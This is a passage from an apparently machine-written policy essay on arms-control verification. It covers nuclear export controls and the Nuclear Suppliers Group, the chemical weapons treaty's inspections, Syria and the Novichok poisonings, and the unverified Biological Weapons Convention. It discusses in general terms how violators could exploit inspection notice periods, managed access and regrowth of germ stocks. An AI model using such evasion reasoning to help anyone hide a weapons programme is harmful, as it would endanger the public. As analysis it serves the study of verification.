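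These rules might not have stopped the Malaysian order. A catch-all rule might have required SCOPE to apply for a licence if it had known what the parts were for, but its managers apparently did not know, and the government's experts could not tell by looking at them. The new rules make it easier to prosecute a middleman and to hold a ship, but somebody still has to find out that the order is suspicious.

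### Stopping a programme or slowing it

Export controls have slowed several nuclear programmes, but there is much less evidence that they have stopped one. Pakistan built its bomb despite the controls. Iran received drawings and sample centrifuges in the late 1980s, first enriched uranium in 2006, and has since developed at least ten centrifuge models. North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges around 2000 and showed a visiting American scientist a hall of roughly 2,000 centrifuges in 2010. Both Iran and North Korea bought much of what they needed through their own smuggling networks.

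Libya had more trouble, even though its supplier offered nearly everything. It never received the rotating parts of the advanced centrifuges, which are the hardest parts to make. Khan's associates had to plan a workshop in Libya to make components they could not buy elsewhere, and one of them failed to get pipes for it from South Africa after Libya had paid. Some of the second-hand machines Khan supplied were so poor that he had to replace them. He could also charge a great deal. Tenet recalled that when the CIA estimated Libya's bill at $100 million, the Libyans replied that they had thought it was $200 million.

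The effect of export controls is hard to separate from that of incompetence. Much of Libya's equipment never left its packing crates, and better engineers might have done more with it. The physicist R. Scott Kemp argued in 2014 that small teams in several countries had developed working centrifuges with little foreign help, so a competent and patient government could do without the controlled goods. If he is right, controls mostly affect governments that are in a hurry or short of engineers.

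Delay is still valuable by Nitze's standard, because each substitute part a violator has to find gives the other side more time and another chance of detection. But Iran took almost two decades to get from its first purchase to its first enriched uranium, and for most of that time other governments did not know enough or try hard enough to stop it.

### The complaint that suppliers run a cartel

Many importing countries object that a few suppliers have written rules for everyone else and use them to keep poorer countries dependent. The suppliers meet in private, and refusing an export can look like a breach of the NPT's bargain, which includes access to peaceful nuclear technology.

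The NSG replies that its members are fulfilling their own duty not to help anyone build a bomb, and that most of them are importers who must give the same assurances as non-members. According to the account the IAEA circulated, members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. This record would strongly support the NSG's reply if outsiders could check it, but refusal notices are confidential. It also leaves out buyers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

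The Nuclear Suppliers Group is only partly a cartel. Its members compete for reactor contracts and do not restrict sales to raise prices, but they do treat some buyers better than others. In 1992 they agreed to sell trigger-list items only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under safeguards, apart from the five recognised nuclear powers. India, whose first test had led to the group's creation, never joined the NPT and tested again in 1998. In September 2008, after a campaign by the United States, the members exempted India from the 1992 rule.

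In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, accept IAEA safeguards on the civilian ones, continue its moratorium on testing and tighten its export controls. Suppliers may now sell to the safeguarded plants. Supporters said the deal put more of India's industry under inspection. Critics answered that imported fuel would let India save its own uranium for weapons, and that India got nuclear trade without giving up the bomb, as other countries had done. Whether or not the deal improved inspection in India, the critics were right about the precedent. Pakistan wanted the same terms but didn't get them.

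The same dispute arose in August 2026, at talks in Geneva on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some importing countries wanted a way to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporters insisted on their sovereign right to decide. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* called the issue "deeply contested". Delegates provisionally agreed on one paragraph about restrictions on transfers after rewording it to recall what earlier conferences had accepted. They left part of the paragraph open for the last session, scheduled for December.

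A right of appeal would address the complaint about secrecy. Exporting governments probably resist it because it could force them to reveal the intelligence behind a refusal or to approve a sale they distrust.

### Consensus since 2022

Any member can block a change to the lists. This became a bigger problem after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because both countries belong to the NSG, the missile regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

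The NSG has kept working, at least on routine business. It held a plenary every year from 2022 to 2025 and issued revised dual-use guidelines in July 2023. The results it reports for 2024 and 2025 are mostly updates to its advice on good practice. The Australia Group has been less exposed to disputes with Russia, which is not a member.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have had more difficulty, failing to agree on many proposed additions to its control list. From 2023 several of them, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, imposed their own controls on items such as quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. Old entries stay on a list when members cannot agree, so a deadlock weakens controls on new technologies more than controls on older ones such as centrifuge parts. Governments can fill the gap by adopting similar national controls, but a buyer may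 then find a supplier in a member country that has not adopted them.

### Whose records the system collects

Licensing offices collect information about exporters, their customers, the shippers and the goods. Their files include buyers of five-axis milling machines, and may include engineers who send the machines' technical drawings abroad, but not people who buy a drill or a laptop in their own country. The NSG exempts published information and basic scientific research from its controls.

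Catch-all rules reach further because they can apply to any product. They make exporters responsible for noticing when a customer's story makes no sense, without requiring the state to record every sale. Exporters of more ordinary goods have more customers to question and are less likely to recognise one who is lying.

Intelligence agencies, rather than licensing offices, found Khan's network by recruiting people inside it. The Malaysian police named seven middlemen besides Tahir, and the IAEA traced suppliers and workshops to 13 countries. The intelligence agencies have not published how they got their first leads, and intercepted communications may have helped. But their targets were a known nuclear scientist and the people who traded with him, and the longest delay came after the agencies had identified him, while they waited to learn more.

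## Declarations and inspections in the chemical industry

Export controls are less effective against a government that can make what it needs at home, and most industrial countries can make the ingredients of chemical weapons. The Australia Group's members license exports of these chemicals, but many of them are also used to make pesticides, dyes and medicines, often with the same equipment. Chemical plants are also far more common than uranium enrichment, which is rare enough to stand out, so the Chemical Weapons Convention has to cover an industry with far too many plants to guard.

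The Convention's ban on chemical weapons covers any chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, even if it is on none of the Convention's lists, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a handbook for student conferences. Chlorine, for example, is unlisted, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but it becomes a chemical weapon when a helicopter drops it on a town.

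The ban on chemical weapons is defined by purpose, whereas the Acheson-Lilienthal board wanted a uranium ban to cover operations whatever their motive. A ban by purpose covers substances that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors can't see a purpose, so they also need something they can count.

### Destroying the declared stocks

Existing weapons were the easiest to count. A state that joins the Convention must declare its stocks and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes. According to the OPCW (2025), inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023, when the United States finished its share, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. One of the eight still insists that the OPCW keep its name secret, though most observers take it to be South Korea. Fourteen states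 also declared 97 former production plants, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

The Convention has 193 members, which according to the OPCW account for 98% of the world's population. Of the four states outside it, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed, and Israel signed but did not ratify. Members may not trade the more dangerous listed chemicals with these four, which gives a country with a chemical industry a commercial reason to join.

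Destroying the declared stocks was a great achievement, but it covered only the weapons that governments admitted to having. Destroying old weapons also does not stop a chemical plant from making new ones.

### Which plants a state must declare

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. It also covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals but have equipment that could make listed ones. Declaration thresholds are higher for chemicals with more legitimate commercial use, so a small laboratory handling a common chemical does not have to file a declaration.

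| Type of plant | What it handles | Main threshold for declaring it | Open to routine inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with almost no use except in weapons | Any amount, apart from small laboratory quantities | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | Riskier chemicals with modest commercial uses | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 | 18% |
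| Schedule 3 | Risky chemicals that industry uses in bulk | 30 tonnes a year | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes for some types | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

Companies send their figures to a national office, which passes them to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*, Britain submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025. But 26 of the 102 states that filed such a declaration in 2024 missed the deadline.

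The OPCW also compares what exporting and importing countries report about the same trade, but this works badly. Of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals large enough to declare in 2023, the two countries' figures didn't match for 567, or 70%. Most of the mismatches are probably clerical, because countries classify mixtures differently and a shipment may leave in December and arrive in January. But members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that year, and nobody could find a few stolen tonnes in accounts like these, whereas the IAEA knows roughly how large its measurement errors are.

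### One inspection, from the draw to the report

Suppose a British company makes several hundred tonnes a year of an unlisted chemical for paint. Its plant enters a draw for inspection with thousands of others. The draw is partly random, with weights that reflect each plant's characteristics and spread inspections among countries. It also makes recently inspected mixed sites less likely to be chosen again.

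If the draw picks the plant, the OPCW must give at least five days' notice. A few inspectors arrive with officials from the national office. Company staff spend up to three hours explaining what the plant makes, how the site is laid out and which areas are hazardous. The inspectors then walk through the plant and compare it with the declaration. They check whether the tanks, pipes and safety equipment are suited to making a paint ingredient, ask the staff questions, and may look at production records if both sides agree that this would help. They look mainly for signs of a Schedule 1 chemical.

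The company may have a process that it wants to keep secret from foreign inspectors. The Convention allows "managed access", under which the host can put away papers, cover equipment, switch off screens, or let only one inspector into a room. If the inspectors take a sample, their software can show matches with listed chemicals and conceal everything else. A host with many buildings can ask the inspectors to pick a certain number at random to inspect. A host that limits access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way, for example by showing them delivery records for the contents of a covered tank.

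Managed access had been in force for three years when Joy wrote, and it already gave companies some of the trade secret protection he said they would need. A violator could also use it to hide a crime by calling it a trade secret, but if a host covers too much, the inspectors will have an unresolved question to put in their report.

An inspection of such a plant lasts no more than 24 hours unless the host agrees to extend it. The inspectors then give the host their preliminary findings, and a final report follows within weeks. In 2024, these inspections took an average of about eight inspector-days, counting each inspector's days separately.

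Inspectors recorded no "uncertainties", the OPCW's term for doubts about compliance that they could not settle on site, in the 200 industry inspections that year. Eleven inspections raised issues needing further attention, and 108 ended with a request for more information in the declaration. Inspectors also visited three plants that turned out to be exempt, because someone had filled in the forms wrongly. The lack of uncertainties could mean that the industry is honest, or that the inspections are too light to detect violations. Five days' notice is long enough to clean a plant. Laboratory analysis can sometimes find what cleaning has missed, but inspectors took samples on only six of the 200 visits.

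### The odds of a visit

Nearly nine in ten of the plants open to inspection belong to the group that makes unlisted chemicals. The chance that one of them received an inspector in 2024 was therefore

137 ÷ 4,441 ≈ 3.1%

or about once in 32 years. At that rate, a plant has a 73% chance of going ten years without a visit. The real chance varies by country, because the Convention allows at most 20 inspections a year of Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants in any one state. In a country with 1,000 such plants the annual chance cannot exceed 2%, whereas in a country with only a handful it can be much higher.

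The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections every year from 2015 to 2019, then 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021, during the pandemic. It planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025. In its budget decision, the OPCW (2025) noted the approval of 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India argued in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that 241 would only restore the old level. If all 41 inspections added to the 2025 plan went to plants making unlisted chemicals, such a plant's annual chance of inspection would be about 4%, so returning to 241 matters less than the diplomatic argument over it might suggest.

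Money limits the number of visits. The OPCW employs around 500 people, and its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, of which €33.2 million is for verification. The verification budget comes to about €6,600 for each plant open to inspection, before subtracting the cost of work in places such as Syria. By comparison, the IAEA's regular safeguards budget in 2023 was about €119,000 for each place it covered.

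The OPCW has not received even this budget in full. According to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members in November 2026 that a quarter of the year's money was missing, largely because the United States had not paid. She said the organisation would pause its operational activities in December.

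Routine inspection is thus a weak deterrent for a government determined to cheat. Still, it makes using a declared commercial plant somewhat risky, which probably pushes a violator towards a secret site that needs its own staff, equipment and supplies. Inspectors have no routine right to visit a secret site, so the Convention has a separate procedure for finding one.

### Challenge inspections

Any member can ask the OPCW to search any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the search only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. This is close to the "anytime, anywhere" inspection that Nitze said the United States did not want on its own soil in 1987.

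Even an "anytime" inspection can take days to get inside a site. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. From their landing, it has up to 36 hours to take them to the edge of the site, where they can watch the exits, and up to 108 hours to let them in. Counting the notice, a violator could have two days to drive things away and five days to clean up. Managed access applies here too.

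No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several have publicly accused other members of keeping chemical weapons. Governments seldom explain why, but the risks are fairly clear. The accuser has to name a place, which may reveal how it got its information, and the accused may retaliate by demanding a search of one of the accuser's laboratories.

An empty-handed search would also be embarrassing. Suppose that a government is 80% sure that a site holds chemical weapons, and that inspectors would find them half the time if they were there. After a clean search, the government should still be about 67% sure:

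(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

The accused state would nevertheless announce that international inspectors had cleared it.

The procedure may deter cheating without anyone using it, but a threat that nobody has carried out since 1997 becomes less believable with time. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more dramatic a first request would be. In practice, members have preferred to ask for technical help after an attack or to set up special missions, as in Syria.

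### Syria's incomplete declaration

In August 2013, rockets carrying nerve agent killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria was not yet a member of the Convention, but it joined to avert Western airstrikes, as Kurdistan24's *What 34 Boxes Reveal About Syria's Hidden Weapons Infrastructure* recounts. The Convention took effect there on 14 October. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors and several navies removed them from the country during a civil war, and other members destroyed them. All 27 production plants that Syria declared have also been destroyed.

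But Syria's declaration was false. Inspectors questioned it for a decade, and Bashar al-Assad's government amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and work on six chemical warfare agents that it had left out. The OPCW raised 26 problems and had resolved only seven by the end of 2024. The chemical attacks also continued, and OPCW (2026) lists four reports since 2020 in which its investigators identified Syrian government forces as the perpetrators. Syria would not let these investigators in. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not change its behaviour.

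Assad fled in December 2024, and the new government gave inspectors access. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 sites besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited more than 20 by May 2026. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with thousands of pages of records. Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026) reports that some of the bombs were of the type used against two towns in 2017, and some of the rockets were of the type used in the Ghouta attack. UN News' *Syria* reports that Russia's delegate to the Security Council objected to how quickly the OPCW seemed to be assigning blame.

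By October, the new authorities had destroyed 42 munitions and regained Syria's suspended rights. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office welcomed both developments in its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Most of the suspected sites still need a visit, and the pause in December may delay the work.

The 2013 deal probably removed most of Syria's chemical weapons by weight, and with another 1,300 tonnes the government could have killed many more people. But Assad kept enough for repeated attacks on civilians. Inspectors suspected almost from the start that he had kept some, so the deal failed mainly because they didn't get enough access and violations weren't adequately punished.

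The inspectors made their discoveries once they could enter buildings, read files and interview the programme's former experts. As in Iraq, watching citizens would not have helped, because the secret police already did that for the government that was hiding the weapons. The case for surveillance is stronger now that the old government has gone, but it is a case for targeted monitoring of the people who worked on the programme and those who might buy from them. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could deal with them, and Randa Slim of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told Military Times that former officials could profit by selling materials to armed groups.

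### The Novichok poisonings

In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed the last of the roughly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed and Russia had never declared. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman unconnected to them, died that July after coming into contact with a discarded container of the poison.

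Britain blames Russian operatives for the attack. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, also lists the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020 and his death in a Russian prison in 2024. Britain considers it highly likely that another toxin caused his death. Russia denies all of this.

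Novichoks were not on the schedules in 2018, but the attack was already illegal because the Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. Members added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year, in the first expansion of the lists since the treaty was written. States must now declare any plant that makes the agents, but a government that uses them for murder is unlikely to do so. An assassination also requires too little of the agent for checks on tonnages or large plants to detect. The violation killed someone, even though it was militarily insignificant by Nitze's standard.

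Surveillance did help investigators after the poisonings. British police used thousands of hours of camera footage to trace two suspects from the airport to Salisbury, and journalists later identified men who had been following Navalny, partly from leaked Russian phone and travel records. Some of this material came from systems that record everybody, so it is evidence that mass surveillance helps solve such crimes. It is much weaker evidence that surveillance prevents them. Britain already had the cameras in 2018, and neither they nor Russia's extensive monitoring of its own population stopped anyone from making the poison. If Britain is right about who was responsible for the Salisbury attack, it was the same Russian state that ran this monitoring.

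### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, partly because soldiers who are gassed cannot tell whether it is something worse and may retaliate with chemical weapons. Since possessing tear gas is legal, an inspector who finds a crate of it has not found a violation. By the end of 2024, 137 states had declared that they held tear gas or similar agents.

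Ukraine has accused Russian forces of using such agents repeatedly at the front since the full-scale invasion of 2022, and Russia has made similar accusations against Ukraine. After an incident near the village of Illinka in September 2024, Ukraine asked the OPCW for help. An OPCW team collected witness statements, checked the data in digital files and received a spent grenade and two soil samples from the Ukrainians. Two laboratories, working separately, found tear gas in all three samples. The findings were good evidence that someone had used tear gas in a trench, but such visits don't assign blame.

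In November 2026, Ukraine published its own investigation, which concluded that Russia was violating the Convention. According to a British statement, the OPCW's staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met OPCW standards. Britain wants the OPCW itself to identify those responsible, as it did in Syria. That would need the support of enough members, and it would not be enough on its own to make Russia stop.

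Mass surveillance of civilians would add almost nothing here, because the suspects are soldiers, their governments issue the grenades, and drones from both armies already film much of the front line.

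## A ban without inspectors: the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is two decades older than the Chemical Weapons Convention and has no inspectors. President Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and in 1971 it and the United States agreed on a draft without them.

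Like the chemical treaty, the Convention defines its ban by purpose. Members may not make or keep germs or toxins of types or in amounts that medical, protective or other peaceful purposes do not justify. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The ban does not mention research, which leaves governments room to study how an attack would work so they can defend against it.

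### What members do instead

Each member must pass whatever laws it needs to stop people on its territory from making these weapons. Nobody checks whether the laws are adequate, and some came late. The United States joined in 1975, but Congress did not make possession of biological weapons a crime until 1990.

Members also agreed in 1986 to send one another yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures. These cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, disease outbreaks, relevant laws and past weapons work. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), which collects the reports, counts a record 113 in 2024, from about 60% of members. By mid-September 2025, 108 of the 189 members had filed that year's report. *BWC confidence building measures* states that the share of members filing did not pass half until 2021, that the reports are not legally binding, and that the Convention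 has no body to analyse them.

Few officials seem to read the reports either. In late 2024 the support unit polled about 60 officials who handle the treaty for their governments. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other members' reports, while 59% said they rarely or never did. These figures come from *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025), an automatic transcript in which the unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, also said the reports were no substitute for verification. About 65% of the 2025 reports were closed to the public, and 35 members had never filed one, down from 62 in 2020.

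The convention's support unit is tiny compared with the OPCW, which has a staff of around 500. Members raised the unit's staff from three to four in 2022, and the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) names five people and an intern.

A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Cuba asked for consultations in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, but the meeting did not settle the question. In 2022 Russia became the first member to take a complaint to the Council, saying that the United States and Ukraine were running weapons laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

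The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack. *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), reports that 649 experts are on the list for such missions. They investigate only alleged use, so they cannot investigate a secret factory until someone has allegedly used its weapons.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

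The Soviet Union signed the Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. It gave much of the new work to Biopreparat, an organisation that made real medicines as a cover for developing weapons. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites. The Soviet government filed yearly reports from their start in 1987 but mentioned none of this in them.

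The Soviet army had its own germ plants, including Compound 19 in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome autopsy specimens* reports that anthrax killed nearly 70 people there in April and May 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies thought the victims had inhaled spores from the military site, and in 1980 the United States asked for an explanation. Soviet officials again blamed meat and defended that account for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible.

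Meselson later led the team that disproved it, visiting the city in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, had confiscated hospital records, but local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes. The team interviewed the families of the dead to find out where each victim had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther out along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

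Kanatjan Alibekov, a former first deputy chief of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown the other way. He did not work at the plant, so his account of the filter is better treated as informed hearsay and his estimate of the deaths as a guess.

Biopreparat stayed secret through the outbreak and the dispute over it, until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. He had run one of its institutes in Leningrad and could describe the network from inside. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who let their experts visit four sites in January 1991. The visitors saw chambers for testing clouds of germs. At the Vector laboratory, a technician told one of them that he was working with smallpox, although only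 the Moscow laboratory had permission to hold it. Their hosts denied having a weapons programme.

Alibekov left for the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said. The same year, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Russia also acknowledged the Soviet programme in its yearly report, and Yeltsin ordered an end to any remaining work.

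In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their sites to one another. British and American teams visited several former Biopreparat plants, and Russian teams visited sites in the other two countries. One of those sites was an Indiana plant that the United States had built to make germ weapons during the Second World War, and where the drug company Pfizer later made antibiotics. The Russians reportedly treated its old equipment as evidence of a current weapons programme. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites, and the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. When PBS Frontline reported on the outbreak, Russia had still not let Western inspectors into Compound 19.

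### What would have exposed the programme sooner

Most of the evidence the Meselson team used existed within weeks of the leak. The team needed the victims' movements, the dates they fell ill and a weather record. If the Convention had given members a right to send doctors to a suspicious outbreak, a team could probably have traced the spores to Compound 19 in 1979, provided it arrived before the KGB took the records. That would have proved a violation, but not the existence of Biopreparat, whose sites were elsewhere.

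Inspections might have exposed the large plants. Biopreparat's factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could make anthrax by the tonne, and inspectors would have asked why a civilian plant needed bunkers and aerosol chambers. The visitors in 1991 became suspicious within days, but Pasechnik had already told them what to look for. Without his information, they might have accepted more of the explanations they were given.

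Insiders were the best source of information about the Soviet programme, but no senior one got out until 14 years after the treaty entered into force. KGB surveillance of insiders helped keep the programme secret, as surveillance also did in Iraq and Syria.

Financial and criminal investigations exposed the programme of another member, South Africa, which had joined the Convention in 1975. In 1981 its apartheid government began Project Coast, which developed chemical and biological weapons through front companies and was run by an army doctor, Wouter Basson. Investigators had been looking into the project's finances for years when police arrested Basson in 1997 on suspicion of dealing in ecstasy and then found trunks full of project documents. In 1998 scientists told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that they had put poisons and germs into chocolates and cigarettes for assassinations.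 A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

The amounts involved in Project Coast were far too small for an inspector of large factories to notice. But the project still needed state money, companies and staff, which auditors could follow without monitoring the population.

### Why germs are hard to inspect

A germ weapons programme can fit into an ordinary laboratory. Around 2000, an American defence agency tested this by having a team build a small germ production plant in Nevada from openly sold parts. The team grew harmless relatives of anthrax, and its purchases apparently alarmed nobody.

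Inspectors can't learn much from the equipment either. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a weapon, and after a thorough cleaning it can go back to vaccines. A freeze-dryer can preserve either product. An inspector can find equipment that seems too large or too well protected for its stated use, as the visitors to the Soviet sites did, but the Russian visitors to Indiana claimed to have found such equipment there too.

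Bacteria also multiply, like the smallpox virus, so inspectors cannot account for them by weight. A bacterium that divides every half-hour goes through 48 doublings in a day:

2^48 ≈ 280 trillion cells

At about a trillionth of a gram each, 280 trillion bacteria weigh about 280 grams. In a real flask, the food would run out well before they reached that weight unless someone kept adding more, but the size of the stock still depends far more on the food supply than on how many cells it started from. A government can therefore destroy its stock before an inspection, keep a single vial, and grow the stock again afterward.

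Growth medium, the nutrient mix in which laboratories grow bacteria, is easier to track. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq found that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of it, far more than hospitals could have used, and that about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made germs for weapons. These inspectors had stronger powers than any treaty gives, and a smaller programme would have needed much less growth medium, but the case shows that biology has some chokepoints.

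### The protocol that the United States rejected

Members began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. It would require governments to declare their biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and highest-security laboratories. A new organisation would briefly visit a random selection of these sites and could investigate other sites after an accusation.

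That July, the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat, who could hide a small programme or pass it off as medicine. They also said that foreign inspectors would learn the weaknesses of American biodefence and the trade secrets of drug companies. The companies remembered the visit to Indiana and had lobbied hard about trade secrets.

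Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not have to catch every cheat, because declarations and visits would force a violator to keep a false story consistent for years. It would also finally provide a place to take accusations. They added that the chemical industry already operated under managed access. In September, the *New York Times* reported on several secret American biodefence projects, including the Nevada plant, and critics suspected that the government had wanted to avoid declaring them.

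The American argument against the protocol was weak for large programmes, because inspections would have made something like Biopreparat much riskier for the government running it. The argument was strong for small programmes like Project Coast, which the protocol would hardly have affected. Nitze's test would favour the protocol if only large programmes mattered militarily, but a small quantity of a contagious germ can do great harm. The fear of losing secrets was reasonable, though no more so than in chemistry, where the United States had accepted inspectors.

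The talks ran by consensus, so one government could end them. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), some delegates wanted to continue without the Americans. In December 2001, on the last day of the review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference broke up without a final declaration.

### The talks since 2022

Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when the review conference set up a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group also decides by consensus. It missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, and that December the members' annual meeting closed on its first day because the members could not agree on a programme or rules of procedure. Russia had raised the procedural objections, and according to CBW Events, none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave it explicit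 support.

The working group's August 2026 session started badly but improved. On the first day, delegates refused to confirm in public some of the wording they had accepted in private, and the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, ended the meeting early. By the last day, they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The United Nations transcript records that Meyer compared the work to climbing in the Himalaya, where the last steps are the problem.

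| Subject | Provisionally agreed | Still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Most of the list of topics for a new working group to discuss | Whether any future arrangement could be legally binding |
| Yearly reports | The whole section | Nothing in this section |
| Scientific advice | Annual reports to members, with a compilation every five years | The role of consensus; regional and gender balance among the experts |
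| Help for poorer members | Much of the structure | Who may pay into the trust fund; who sits on the steering group |

Members also still disagree about export controls. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, but in August the United States held up several points too. It questioned wording about legally binding measures, for example, and opposed letting donors such as the European Union pay into the fund.

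On verification, the Dutch delegation's compromise would only have the new working group discuss banned activities, the types and quantities of germs and toxins, and equipment for delivering them, according to a United Nations transcript. Even if the compromise were adopted in full, the Convention would gain another group to discuss verification but no inspectors. The provisions for scientific advice may matter sooner. Meyer opened the session by citing reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and the Convention has no permanent scientific body to assess such claims.

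Everything members have agreed lapses if they reject the report as a whole. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to wonder whether they could instead work through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of germ weapons and has no trade rules to dispute.

The group has not yet produced a result. UNODA lists the final session for 7–11 December 2026, and the members' annual meeting follows on 14–16 December. The next review conference, in 2027, will decide what to do with whatever the group produces.

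### Few programmes, or few discoveries

Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the Convention has been more successful than its weak means of enforcement suggest. Biological weapons did not become as widespread as many people feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. On this view, a shared revulsion at germ weapons provided most of the restraint that inspectors provide under other treaties.

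Low military value may explain as much of the restraint as revulsion does. Germs take days to make anyone ill, sunlight kills many of them, and a change of wind can carry them back to the attacker. A government with nuclear weapons has a quicker and more predictable threat. But the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads and still spent two decades developing germ weapons while bound by the treaty, so neither revulsion nor low military value was enough to stop it.

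Sceptics answer that without verification nobody knows how many programmes exist. The largest programme in history stayed hidden until a defector described it, and a smaller one would have fewer people who could defect.

The lack of discoveries proves more if programmes are easy to expose. The table gives the chance that all secret programmes stay hidden for 20 years, assuming each has the same chance of exposure every year, independently of the others.

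| Secret programmes | 5% chance of exposure a year | 1% chance of exposure a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 82% |
| 2 | 13% | 67% |
| 10 | Less than 0.01% | 13% |

The percentages are invented, but 5% may be roughly right for a programme with thousands of staff and 1% for one with a few dozen. If so, the optimists are probably right that few states have large programmes, because ten large programmes are unlikely to have all stayed secret. But one or two small programmes could easily have escaped notice, and even ten might have, so the sceptics are right about those.

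The US State Department has said in its compliance reports that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. Both countries deny it, and no inspector has the right to investigate.

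## Funding conditions and local review: the recombinant DNA guidelines

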